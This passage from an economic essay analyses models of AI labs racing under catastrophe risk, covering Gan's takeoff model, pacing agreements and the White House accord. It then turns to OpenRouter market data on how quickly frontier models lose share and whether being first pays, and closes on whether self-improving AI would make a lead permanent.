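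Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added the risk of an AI disaster in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team in their model has some capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left over wins, and its level of safety, between 0 and 1, is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. The other main part of the model is "enmity", which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper that builds on the model, describes as how much worse off a team is if a rival wins safely than if the team itself does.

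When two teams know each other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity between them. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would be willing to cut its own safety enough to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the chance falls to 40%. The teams have the same technology in both cases, and they take more risk in the first only because each thinks it would gain nothing from a rival's success.

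Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, applied the idea to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They wrote that if the first-mover advantage in AI is weak or absent, companies are less likely to race to the bottom on safety, because they gain less from being first. They did not predict whether the advantage would be strong, and chose to analyze the more pessimistic case in which it is at least moderate. They also noted that AI development may have no finish line, in which case companies would still have a reason to hurry if the gap between them was small.

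Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates when others don't, small gains for a company that cheats, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates. Belief in a large prize weakens at least two of these conditions, because a company then expects to lose more by holding back alone and to gain more by cheating. They recommend correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, and an inflated estimate of the prize would be a good one to correct.

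### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

These models show the direction of the prize's effect on speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, tries to estimate the size of that effect. It describes three labs in a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a research share, the portion of its computing used to make models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

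A lab that slows down has more time to learn about safety before it reaches each new level of capability, but it also spends more months running dangerous models. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay the value of a month. A racing lab accepts the delay only if this value reaches a level that Gan calls the racing hurdle:

racing hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, and *π* is the prize's share of the labs' combined value at the end. The strength of the contest, *κ* (kappa), measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize.

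The formula comes from a lab's decision about whether to finish a month earlier. The lab would gain *r* from having its money sooner and *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* from better odds of winning. It weighs these gains against only one *N*th of the extra danger, so the hurdle is *N* times the gains.

The hurdle has three parts. With three labs and a discount rate of 0.25% a month, discounting contributes 0.25%, as it would for a single lab with no rivals. The hazard externality adds 0.5%, because a catastrophe at one lab would wipe out all three and each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. The contest adds 7.5%. The total is about 8.3% a month, 33 times what it would be if the labs adopted a common rule, a single research share chosen to maximize their joint profit.

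| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but being early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes that labs' computing doubles every six months, so even a research share of 0.06% eventually gets them to the end of the race. The common rule serves only the labs' interests, since their payoffs leave out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the labs would choose a research share of 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

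The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether one first removes the contest or first makes each lab count all the danger it adds. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first counts all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to every reason to hurry, including the prize.

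Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Removing the contest then closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second, for an average of 44%. In this version, therefore, the hazard externality matters more on average than the contest.

Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing into research, then calculated how strong the contest would have to be to make them do it. These figures are therefore not evidence that the prize is real. If the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75% and the labs move just as fast, the contest's contribution to the hurdle falls from 7.5% a month to about 1%. Below a chance of about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past the assumed speed even without a prize.

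The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and many experts would put the danger much lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these cover the whole future of AI rather than a takeoff at full speed. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, so any haste caused by computing bills would appear in it as an effect of the contest.

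The model is more useful for showing how much a change of belief could matter. In the main version, the prize is worth three times the value each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. If labs thought the two were equal, and nothing else changed, they would cut their research share from 50% to about 8%. The takeoff would last 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. If being early matters that much less than lab leaders think, persuading them of it would do about as much as a common rule with a one-year limit on delay.

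### Slowing down without being forced to

Gan assumes each lab picks one research share and keeps it throughout. Fudenberg and Koh let two companies change speed whenever they like and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, and a company's top speed is 1. Once the leading company's model gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can occur that ends both companies' profits forever. A company's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own model improves and shrinks at a rate *β* as its rival's model improves.

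If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing at full speed regardless of the rival is no longer a stable outcome, and the companies can keep pace with safety without an outside rule. Between these levels, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable outcomes. With *g* = ½, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the two levels are 0.5 and 1.

In one of their examples the danger is 0.9, so either outcome is possible. If its rival will keep racing, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. It therefore races, although both companies would do better if both slowed down. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, recalls that the political scientist Robert Jervis described some arms races as a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the same from the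 other. Pacing here depends on much the same expectation about the rival.

A business doctrine could affect this race in two ways. First, it could raise the companies' estimate of what a better model would earn. Suppose the danger is a constant 0.9 whenever models are ahead of safety, and both companies come to believe that *α* is 3 instead of 2. The lower level then rises to 1, so pacing is no longer stable, even though the technology is as dangerous as before. Second, the doctrine could leave those estimates unchanged but lead each company to expect that its rival will never slow down. In the middle range, that expectation is enough to produce a race, much as calling a game the "Wall Street Game" made students less cooperative.

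Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can see a rival's model only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger secret lead, so in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. This is a serious obstacle to pacing because frontier labs use their best models internally before releasing them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In its model, the risk of catastrophe is part of every competitor's payoff and cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy, so a larger catastrophe deters no one. The disagreement is largely about whether a lab can make itself safer by waiting. A lab that expects its rival to take the same risk a month later has little to gain from waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's pause lowers the danger because the follower is not yet capable enough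 to cause a disaster the leader has avoided.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more companies there are, the larger the share that goes to speed. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. Labs in the Tullock contest lost money on average because they misjudged the prize, but these companies race without misjudging anything. Lab leaders who say that AI could be a disaster and build it anyway are therefore not necessarily influenced by a doctrine.

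Gan also finds that the race is faster with more labs. Takeoff lasts 28 months with two labs and about 15 with four or five. This gives some support to Thiel's view that a monopolist is free to care about the wider world, although the hope of becoming that monopolist drives the race.

The papers differ on what happens when one lab slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if the commitment is credible. In Gan's main version, if one of three labs drops to the research share set by the common rule, the other two cut their shares from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement if the rule bound all three. In the Tullock contest with a prize of 40, a lab whose rival cuts its effort from 10 to 5 reduces its own only from 10 to 9.1.

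### Agreements on safeguards, speed and the prize

Labs could agree to change their safeguards, their speed or the prize itself. Their beliefs about the prize matter even if the agreement covers only speed. Suppose the two labs in the Tullock contest agree to spend 5 each instead of 10. With a prize of 40, each earns 15 by keeping the agreement, while a lab that cheats would spend 9.1 and earn 16.7, a gain of 1.7. If both believe the prize is 100, each expects 45 from keeping the agreement and 60.3 from cheating, a gain of 15.3. The expected gain from cheating is about nine times as large when the labs believe the prize is two and a half times as large.

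Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

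On September 29, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord sets no penalties, though it notes that governments may later turn these steps into law. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

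The accord changes only the safeguards. Each lab can still go as fast as it likes, and it gains as much as before by arriving first. The safeguards may still reduce the risk a lot. If audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 54%. Because better safety makes speed less dangerous, the labs in the model respond by raising their research share to 75%. Without this response, the chance of catastrophe would fall further. Gan probably exaggerates the response, because the model lets labs take computing away from customers without losing revenue. But the accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety research, so the improvement could also be much smaller.

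The accord's audits might help indirectly if they showed labs what their rivals were building, because Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is easier to sustain when labs can't hide their progress. But the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

OpenAI has proposed something closer to a limit on speed. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in November for limits across the industry, with perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

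Altman and Brockman followed on November 30 with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that labs would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each new threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

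If labs kept to such limits, they would behave much like the pacing companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which race until they reach the safety threshold and then advance only as fast as the threshold does. The proposal would therefore slow labs that had reached a limit but not those still below it. It would also shrink the prize somewhat, because a leader that had to stop at the limit would keep its lead only until the others caught up.

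The labs would still compete to pass the next threshold. That could be an improvement if they had to satisfy a strict, independent judge, because better safety work would then be the fastest way forward. If each lab judged itself, the limits would have little effect. OpenAI doesn't seem to want to end the contest, since in its post it praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

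Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from rewards. That can make a model far more capable without making it much better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within the limit and keep racing.

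Kaplan's reply does not change the prize or the speed, and it adds no safeguards. But a limit that labs can evade would not slow them, so the objection has to be settled before any agreement on speed can work. Publishing the figures is a modest step toward letting labs check on one another. It would help more if every lab published the same figures for models it had not yet released.

A windfall clause, under which companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, would directly make winning less valuable. If both labs in the Tullock contest promised to give away 60% of a prize of 40, each would compete for 16 and spend 4 instead of 10. OpenAI's proposal would make winning less valuable only as a side effect, and neither the accord nor Kaplan's reply is meant to do so.

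Gan describes a more radical way to remove the prize, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. No lab could get ahead, and each would have a reason to consider all the danger its research added, because its findings would speed up every lab. In the model, the labs slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. Real open-weight releases fall well short of this, because labs publish late and keep some research private. Publication would also give the findings to foreign rivals, an effect Gan leaves out.

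A windfall clause reduces only the financial part of the prize, so it would not have eased Sutskever's fear of a dictatorship under Hassabis.

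## Whether being first pays in today's AI market

The models of racing assume a prize for being first. For ordinary sales of AI, outsiders can partly measure what a lab gains by being early, because labs sell access to their models at public prices and at least one marketplace publishes how much its customers use each model.

### How fast a leading model loses customers

That marketplace is OpenRouter, where software developers buy access to models from almost every lab through a single account. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, reconstructed its weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026. They treated each version of a model as a separate product because a version's abilities stay the same after its release, so when it loses customers, it is usually because a better model has become available.

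Sixty-two of the versions were frontier models, meaning they ranked in the top tenth of models on sale when they were released. Customers took about a month to adopt a typical frontier model, which then lost half its share of OpenRouter's revenue in twelve weeks and 96% in a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o rose to 18% of revenue but had less than 1% a year after its launch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% in early 2025, then lost three-quarters of that share in the four weeks after Anthropic released its successor.

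Most models lose more market share to rivals' models than to newer models from the same lab. Among the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. The labs' own newer models took about a tenth under the simplest assumptions, or about a third if customers switch more easily between models from the same lab. In the second case the losses add up to more than 100%, because the old model would otherwise have gained share. Price cuts accounted for almost none of the loss. Labs seldom change a model's price after release, but rivals bring out better models at similar prices, so the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71% a year.

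Zhang and colleagues explain the speed of the decline with a short formula:

rate of decline = *θ*(1 − *s*)*g*

Here *θ* (theta) is customers' sensitivity to capability, *s* is the model's own share of the market, and *g* is how fast the alternatives improve. The unit of capability is one standard deviation across the models on sale. A model that is one unit better than an otherwise identical competitor gets about 15 times as much use, so *θ* is 2.74. The frontier advances by 1.03 units a year, and a typical frontier version has 1.6% of the market. The formula predicts a decline of 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or about 2.78 log points a year, which would leave *e*<sup>−2.78</sup>, or 6%, of the original share. Zhang and colleagues measured a loss to other models of 2.56 log points, which would leave 8%.

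The formula also gives a rough estimate of how quickly a lab would lose market share if it stopped releasing models. A lab with 27% of the market would begin to lose share at a rate of 87% a year. Much of that loss would happen because other labs kept releasing models. If every lab that sells closed models stopped at once, each would still lose about 41% a year to open-weight models and other alternatives. The 41% estimate assumes that open-weight models would keep improving just as fast, which is doubtful because their makers learn a lot from the closed ones. If their progress slowed, the loss would be smaller.

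How quickly a leading model loses its share depends on what customers use it for.

| Use | Share of OpenRouter's classified usage | Time for a frontier version to lose half its share | Sensitivity to capability (*θ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 3.0 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | 2.1 |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks | 1.7 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 2.2 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 2.2 |
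| Translation | 0.9% | No decline | 1.8 |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | 0.5 |

Programmers care most about having the best model and abandon an old one fastest. The formula predicts how quickly users leave an old model fairly well across twelve uses taken together, but it fails for translation, where it predicts a clear decline in use that does not appear in the data. Translators seem to adopt new models so slowly that a version is still gaining customers months after its release.

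### What a falling share leaves out

A model can lose most of its share and still earn nearly as much as before if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version whose share fell to a twelfth of its starting level would have earned the same amount. The median version still on sale after a year was earning only 8% less than it had after its first month. But OpenRouter has grown faster than OpenAI and Anthropic, and at their growth rates the drop would have been 67% to 78%.

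A lab also keeps what it learned by building the model, and its data, methods and infrastructure go into the next one. Zhang and colleagues estimated how long this advantage lasts for labs whose releases had put them ahead of the other leading developers. The lead in capability shrank by 39% to 50% a year (0.5 to 0.7 log points), compared with 96% for a single version's share. At that rate, between a quarter and a little over a third of the lead would remain after two years. The estimate is rough, since one version of it is compatible with anything from 16% to 76% a year. Still, it suggests that a lab can stay ahead much longer than any of its models.

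OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, by editing one line of code, and many joined for that freedom. The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Zhang and colleagues expect contracts to slow the decline. Inside a chatbot, they expect an old model to disappear at least as fast, because the lab usually moves everyone to the new one. But the lab keeps those users when they change models.

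These figures allow a rough estimate of how much revenue a lab loses through a short delay. Suppose the market isn't growing and a model's share halves every twelve weeks. A lab that holds back a finished model for four weeks then loses about a fifth of the model's lifetime revenue. The real loss is smaller, because the lab's previous model keeps some of the sales and later sales are worth more in a growing market. Once the new model is out, it faces the same competitors it would have faced on that date if released earlier. Labs therefore have a good reason to release promptly, but this isn't a first-mover advantage, because releasing early doesn't increase the model's later sales.

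### Too little investment, before counting the danger

Zhang and colleagues conclude that labs invest too little in improving their models, even though a model's value disappears so fast. A lab that improves its model takes some profit from rivals, which benefits the lab but not society as a whole, and this encourages too much investment. However, customers also gain more from the improvement than they pay, and a lab that ignores this extra gain will invest too little. Under the paper's main assumption about pricing, the profit taken from rivals is only 74% as large as customers' extra gain, and a planner who cared about everyone in the market would value a further improvement 17% more than the lab does.

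This planner counts the labs' profits, the customers' gains and the cost of computing, but not harm from accidents or misuse. If each improvement did harm worth more than about 17% of what the lab gained from it, the conclusion would reverse. Someone who believes there is even a small chance of catastrophe may well think the harm is larger than that. The result is a reason to doubt that racing wastes money, but it does not show whether racing is safe.

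The paper also models two labs that decide each month whether to release a new version. If a release costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, competing labs each release four times a year, while labs that cooperated to maximize their joint profit would each release three times. If a release costs 0.4%, the figures are six and four. Zhang and colleagues count evaluation and safety work among the costs of a release, so requiring more of it would make labs in the model release less often. But the two labs are identical and the model has no equilibrium at some intermediate costs, so these numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts.

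### Loyal to one model at a time

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found similar turnover on OpenRouter during 2025. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first among companies at some point in the year.

The lead looks much more stable when measured by revenue. Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic earned the most on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks. Demirer and colleagues instead measured usage in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a cheap model can process many tokens without earning much. Anthropic didn't keep its position by releasing first. It released 8 of the 30 frontier versions in the part of the data that ends in May 2026, and the median one came out a week after a rival's. This timing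 shows that a company can lead without regularly releasing first, though with so many releases, almost any model will follow another within a few weeks.

Demirer and colleagues estimated that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark score. Yet open-weight models' share of usage peaked at 45% in August 2025 and fell to 25% by December. Customers who pay about eight times as much for the same score must either think the benchmarks miss something or distrust the cheaper models' makers.

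According to Fortune (2026), American models' share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from about 70% to about 30% in the year to August 2026, while Chinese models, many of them open-weight, passed 60%. The most popular model came from Xiaomi, which is better known for its phones and entered the market years after OpenAI. However, a large share of traffic need not bring in much revenue. If Chinese models handled 60% of the tokens at a tenth of the American price, American models with 30% of the tokens would still bring in five times as much revenue.

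Individual companies look much more loyal than these totals suggest. Demirer and colleagues also had data on businesses that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud up to June 2025. In any given month, slightly more than half of these businesses used only one model, and most of the others put over 90% of their usage on a single model.

Both findings can be true because a company can mainly use one model in January and another in May, while data from any single month will show most companies staying with the model they have. Before switching, a company has to test the new model on its own work and adapt its software. It then has little reason to keep paying for the old model, so it moves most of its work to the new one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the eventual shift takes about five and a half weeks.

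The two datasets also cover different customers and choices. Azure offered few closed models except OpenAI's at the time, so part of the apparent loyalty reflects limited choice. Some customers also switch models without switching suppliers. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly took usage from older versions, which resembles the loyalty a pioneer hopes for. But Zhang and colleagues found that, across all frontier models, rivals took most of the lost share.

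### Technology that rivals can't copy

Lieberman and Montgomery identified four possible sources of first-mover advantage: proprietary technology, scarce assets, switching costs and network effects. Open-weight models offer a good test of how long a lab can keep its technology to itself, because their makers have to match closed models without access to them. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives several estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives two more, measuring how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores.

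| Date of estimate | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability, Epoch AI | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability, Epoch AI | About 4 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, Raschka | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Ergo, from Amazon, Raschka | 177 days |

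The data from Zhang and colleagues point to a similar lag. The gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 units of capability between early 2024 and May 2026. At the frontier's pace of about one unit a year, the lag shrank from nine months to four and a half. With a *θ* of 2.74, the leading model would get about eight times as much use as the best open-weight model at the same price under the old gap, and about three times as much under the new one.

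The gap between OpenAI's models and its rivals' has narrowed greatly since 2023. On a scale from the consultancy SemiAnalysis that set the best model of the period at 100, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 76 and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 about 40. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 had practically matched GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. Imitators in Mansfield's study needed up to four years to copy 60% of patented innovations, so an AI lab's technology is unusually hard to protect.

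A short lead can still be very profitable if the lab keeps renewing it. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". If so, customers will always find some work that only the newest models can do. The longer lag in cyber skills also suggests that general test scores may overstate what open-weight models can do. Because labs use their best models internally before selling them, their true lead may be longer than any of these estimates.

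A company seems able to charge well for a good model even if it isn't first. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. It scored 55 on an index of model quality, behind only Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights, so no other company could sell access to it. Now that other companies can run the model on their own computers, Moonshot may find those prices harder to sustain.

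### Chips, power and people

Computing capacity is probably the strongest barrier protecting the leading labs. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers within three days of unveiling Kimi K3 because it ran short of computers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A lab that signed large contracts for computing capacity early can therefore win customers from one that did not.

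This advantage comes from ordering computers early, which a lab can do without being first to release a product. Google had its own chips and data centers long before it had a successful chatbot. Musk founded xAI in 2023, well after OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, and built one of the world's largest AI data centers within about a year. By August 2025, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 model was taking large amounts of OpenRouter usage from Google and Anthropic. Latecomers with enough money can also rent computers, as Anthropic does from Musk's company.

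Electricity is harder to buy quickly, since a large data center can wait years for a connection to the grid. A lab that secures a site with power has an advantage somewhat like that of a petrol station beside a motorway, but there are many sites with power around the world and no lab can take them all.

Talented researchers are scarce too, but they can leave. Anthropic's founders brought experience from OpenAI, and in 2025 Meta hired a group of OpenAI's researchers by offering them very large pay packages. Hiring the best people early helps a lab only as long as it can keep them, and some of what they learn there will end up benefiting its competitors.

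### The cost of leaving

Switching models has become easier for software that sends simple requests. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* describes how programming tools and business software are adopting routing as a standard feature, which sends each request to whichever model suits it best. Sacra sells research to investors and its revenue figures are its own estimates, but the claim about routing doesn't rely on them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so a company can often try one without signing up with a new supplier.

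Businesses increasingly send routine work to cheaper models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that frontier models are more than everyday work needs and that the alternatives could cost up to 50 times less. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) also quotes an unnamed AI investor's prediction that open models will eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. The investor may have a financial stake in that forecast, and even if it is right, the other 5% could be the most profitable part.

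Personal assistants and agents could raise switching costs again. A chatbot that remembers its user's family, projects and preferences is more useful than a new one without that information. An agent connected to a company's email, files and accounts takes effort to replace, because someone has to grant the new agent access and check that it behaves properly. Higher switching costs would favor whichever lab signed up the customer first. But memories are mostly text, which a user can copy, and a capable agent could do much of the work of moving to a competitor. The usage data provide little evidence about which effect is stronger, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who have chosen to stay able to switch models.

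### More users, better models?

Network effects look weak in AI so far. Unlike a telephone, a chatbot can be useful even if nobody else has one. Popularity helps indirectly, because other companies build tools for the most popular models first, and this probably helped OpenAI in its early years. Since then, many suppliers have copied the format in which programs send requests to OpenAI's models, so tools built for one model often work with another.

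Users' data could matter more. People who use a model reveal which answers were helpful, and the lab can use this information to train a better model, which attracts more users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs will benefit from training directly on such feedback and calls this the first clear technical area where they could dominate open-weight models. Makers of open-weight models often can't collect this feedback because other companies run their models.

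The history of ChatGPT suggests that the advantage of user feedback has limits. OpenAI had by far the most popular chatbot for three years, but Google still overtook its best model on several tests in November 2025. Google has a great deal of data from its other products, so this doesn't prove that feedback is unimportant. But if ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI a decisive advantage, its lead over Google should have grown.

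### ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

A lab can keep its customers even when its rivals have better models, so the success of whole companies also matters. Among consumers, ChatGPT is the best evidence that moving early can help. In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT launched, OpenAI said it had 800 million weekly users. Google reported 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app that month, up from 400 million in May. Monthly counts include people who open an app only once or twice a month, so the gap was wider than the difference between these figures.

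ChatGPT kept its lead even though Google could promote Gemini to billions of people through Android and its search engine. Habit and a famous name probably helped, but ChatGPT was also the better product for much of that time, because Bard was a poor rival at first. Nobody can say how many of ChatGPT's users would have stayed if Google had released an equally good chatbot in the same month. OpenAI's code red over Gemini 3 suggests that the company didn't think its users were locked in.

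Among business customers, the pioneer has done worse. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, almost three years before Anthropic offered Claude. In December 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 27%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic and gains if people believe these figures, so the estimates need independent confirmation.

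OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues provide some evidence on whether being first pays. OpenAI earned far more than Anthropic in 2025, but by late 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $68 billion a year, against OpenAI's $50 billion. The companies count cloud sales differently, but that could account for the gap only if Anthropic's partners kept more than a quarter of its revenue. Since OpenAI earns much of its money from consumers, Anthropic's lead among businesses alone is probably larger.

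Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that OpenAI wasted its early advantage. During three years of mostly unchallenged leadership, OpenAI made plans for videos, wearable devices, advertising, shopping agents and a social network, while Anthropic concentrated on programming. The commentary still describes the contest between the two companies as "too close to call". If OpenAI lost its lead with businesses through poor focus, a better-run pioneer might have kept it. But a first-mover advantage that lasts only if the company also makes good decisions is weaker than the one Anthropic described to investors in 2023.

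### A market that moves quickly in both directions

The usage data confirm that AI belongs in the part of Suarez and Lanzolla's matrix where a pioneer is very unlikely to stay ahead. Revenue on OpenRouter grew twelvefold in a year, while frontier models improved so much that a typical model became almost worthless by comparison.

Some parts of the market move more slowly, such as translation, where better models barely displace older ones and a company that wins customers early may keep them for a long time. Demirer and colleagues found that translation was also the most concentrated use on OpenRouter. However, translation users were among the least valuable customers, paying an average of $0.17 per million tokens of input, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimization (making web pages rank higher in search results).

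### Few sellers, but little security

Some economists worry, with good reason, that the AI market will become concentrated. Training a frontier model costs an enormous amount and serving one more customer costs much less, so a big company can spread the cost of training over more sales. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that these economies of scale could tip the market toward a few companies, even though the leaders compete fiercely. In *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (2024), the OECD said it was too early to tell how competition would develop, but warned that some companies might control access to computing and good data.

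The usual measure of market concentration is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares, which ranges from almost 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. For OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2026, it was about 3,500, roughly the same as for a market split equally among three companies. American merger guidelines consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Only three developers had more than 5% of the revenue. Demirer and colleagues counted just ten makers of closed models throughout the last eight months of 2025, while the number of open-weight developers kept growing.

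The opposing view is that a market with few sellers can still be contestable, because newcomers or existing rivals can take customers from any seller that stops improving. A dominant seller would have little monopoly power if it could lose most of its customers within months of a rival's release. The evidence for this view is at least as strong. Prices for a given capability fall by about 70% a year, and companies as different as DeepSeek, xAI and Xiaomi entered late and still won many users.

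One of these views mostly concerns who can afford to compete and the other what happens among those who can, so they conflict less than they seem to. But they have different implications for a lab in a hurry. By the formula from Zhang and colleagues, a model three months behind the frontier gets about half as much use as the leading model at the same price, and one a year behind gets about 6% as much. A lab therefore has strong commercial reasons not to fall a year behind, but a lower price can make up for much of a three-month gap.

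## Whether self-improving AI would make a lead permanent

A lab three months behind today can win back many customers by charging less. The strongest argument for racing is that this will stop being true once AI does most of the work of improving AI. On this argument, the leading lab's research would speed up first, which would give it even better AI researchers, until no other lab could catch up. Past markets would then be a poor guide. De Havilland lost its lead in jet airliners to Boeing, but its Comet airliner, unlike an AI system, could not help design its successor.

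### What the argument needs

To improve itself, AI has to take over research as well as coding. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software in May 2026, but *The State of AI* warns that such a figure describes a team's output, not how the team works. Deciding what to try next is more central to research than writing code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

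For self-improving AI to make a lead permanent, automation must also speed up progress as a whole. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, a project would still take three-quarters as long as before. Researchers also have to test ideas on expensive computers, and thinking faster does not shorten a two-month training run.

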